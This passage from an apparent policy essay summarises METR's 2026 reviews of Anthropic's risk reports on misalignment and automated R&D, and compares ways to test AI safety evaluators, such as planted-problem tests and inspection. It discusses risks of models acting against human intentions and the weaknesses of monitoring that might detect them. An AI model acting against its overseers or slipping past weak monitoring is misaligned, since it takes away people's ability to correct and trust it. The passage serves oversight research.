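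Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

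This resembles a Part I.A finding, in which the conclusion may be right but the evidence doesn't adequately support it. An inspection that checked only whether the conclusion was correct would have missed the problem. The same weak methods could give the same reassuring answer about a later, more capable model, for which that answer might be false.

For the October review, which they called "relatively lightweight", Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't rerun tests. Even so, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one and that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR reports that its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was checking the text.

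METR reviewed Anthropic's work on another risk, that AI could automate research and development, twice in 2026. The table compares all three reviews.

| Review | Evidence METR used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report and some unpublished material | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| August report, models acting against human intentions | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
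| August report, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive unpublished data | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains the verdict on the earlier report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, contains the last verdict. METR disagreed with at least part of Anthropic's case each time, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply approving a client's work.

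More access also made the reviewer's own work harder to check. Alongside the November review, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't examine the removed evidence to decide whether they agree. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusions depended heavily on METR's judgement.

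A second reviewer with the same access could show how much the verdict depends on the choice of reviewer, if both assessed the evidence separately before comparing conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Two of these organisations could do the reviews, though the comparison would be more informative if Anthropic didn't choose both of them.

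### Which approach shows more about an evaluator

Hidden proficiency tests are a very good way to observe ordinary work, because evaluators don't know when to take extra care. Declared tests show ordinary work less well, but they still make evaluators find problems that nobody has pointed out. Inspectors also see ordinary work if evaluators can't predict which jobs will be inspected. But inspectors depend on the records, so they may miss a promising idea that the evaluator never tried.

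Inspection is easier to keep up to date than tests with planted models. Inspectors look at evaluations of current models, whereas a planted model goes out of date almost as quickly as the frontier models it imitates. But inspectors' knowledge can also become outdated, so they would need to keep running evaluations themselves.

The main advantage of testing evaluators on known answers is that it gives evidence of ability that doesn't depend on the examiner's opinion of their methods. An evaluator who finds nine of ten planted problems has shown at least that much ability. Inspection results depend partly on how strict the inspectors are, as the argument over the PCAOB's 2025 figures shows. There is no evidence yet that either approach identifies the evaluators who would find a real, unknown danger in a frontier model. Researchers could first check whether evaluators who do well on planted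 cases also have fewer deficiencies when inspectors read their ordinary work.
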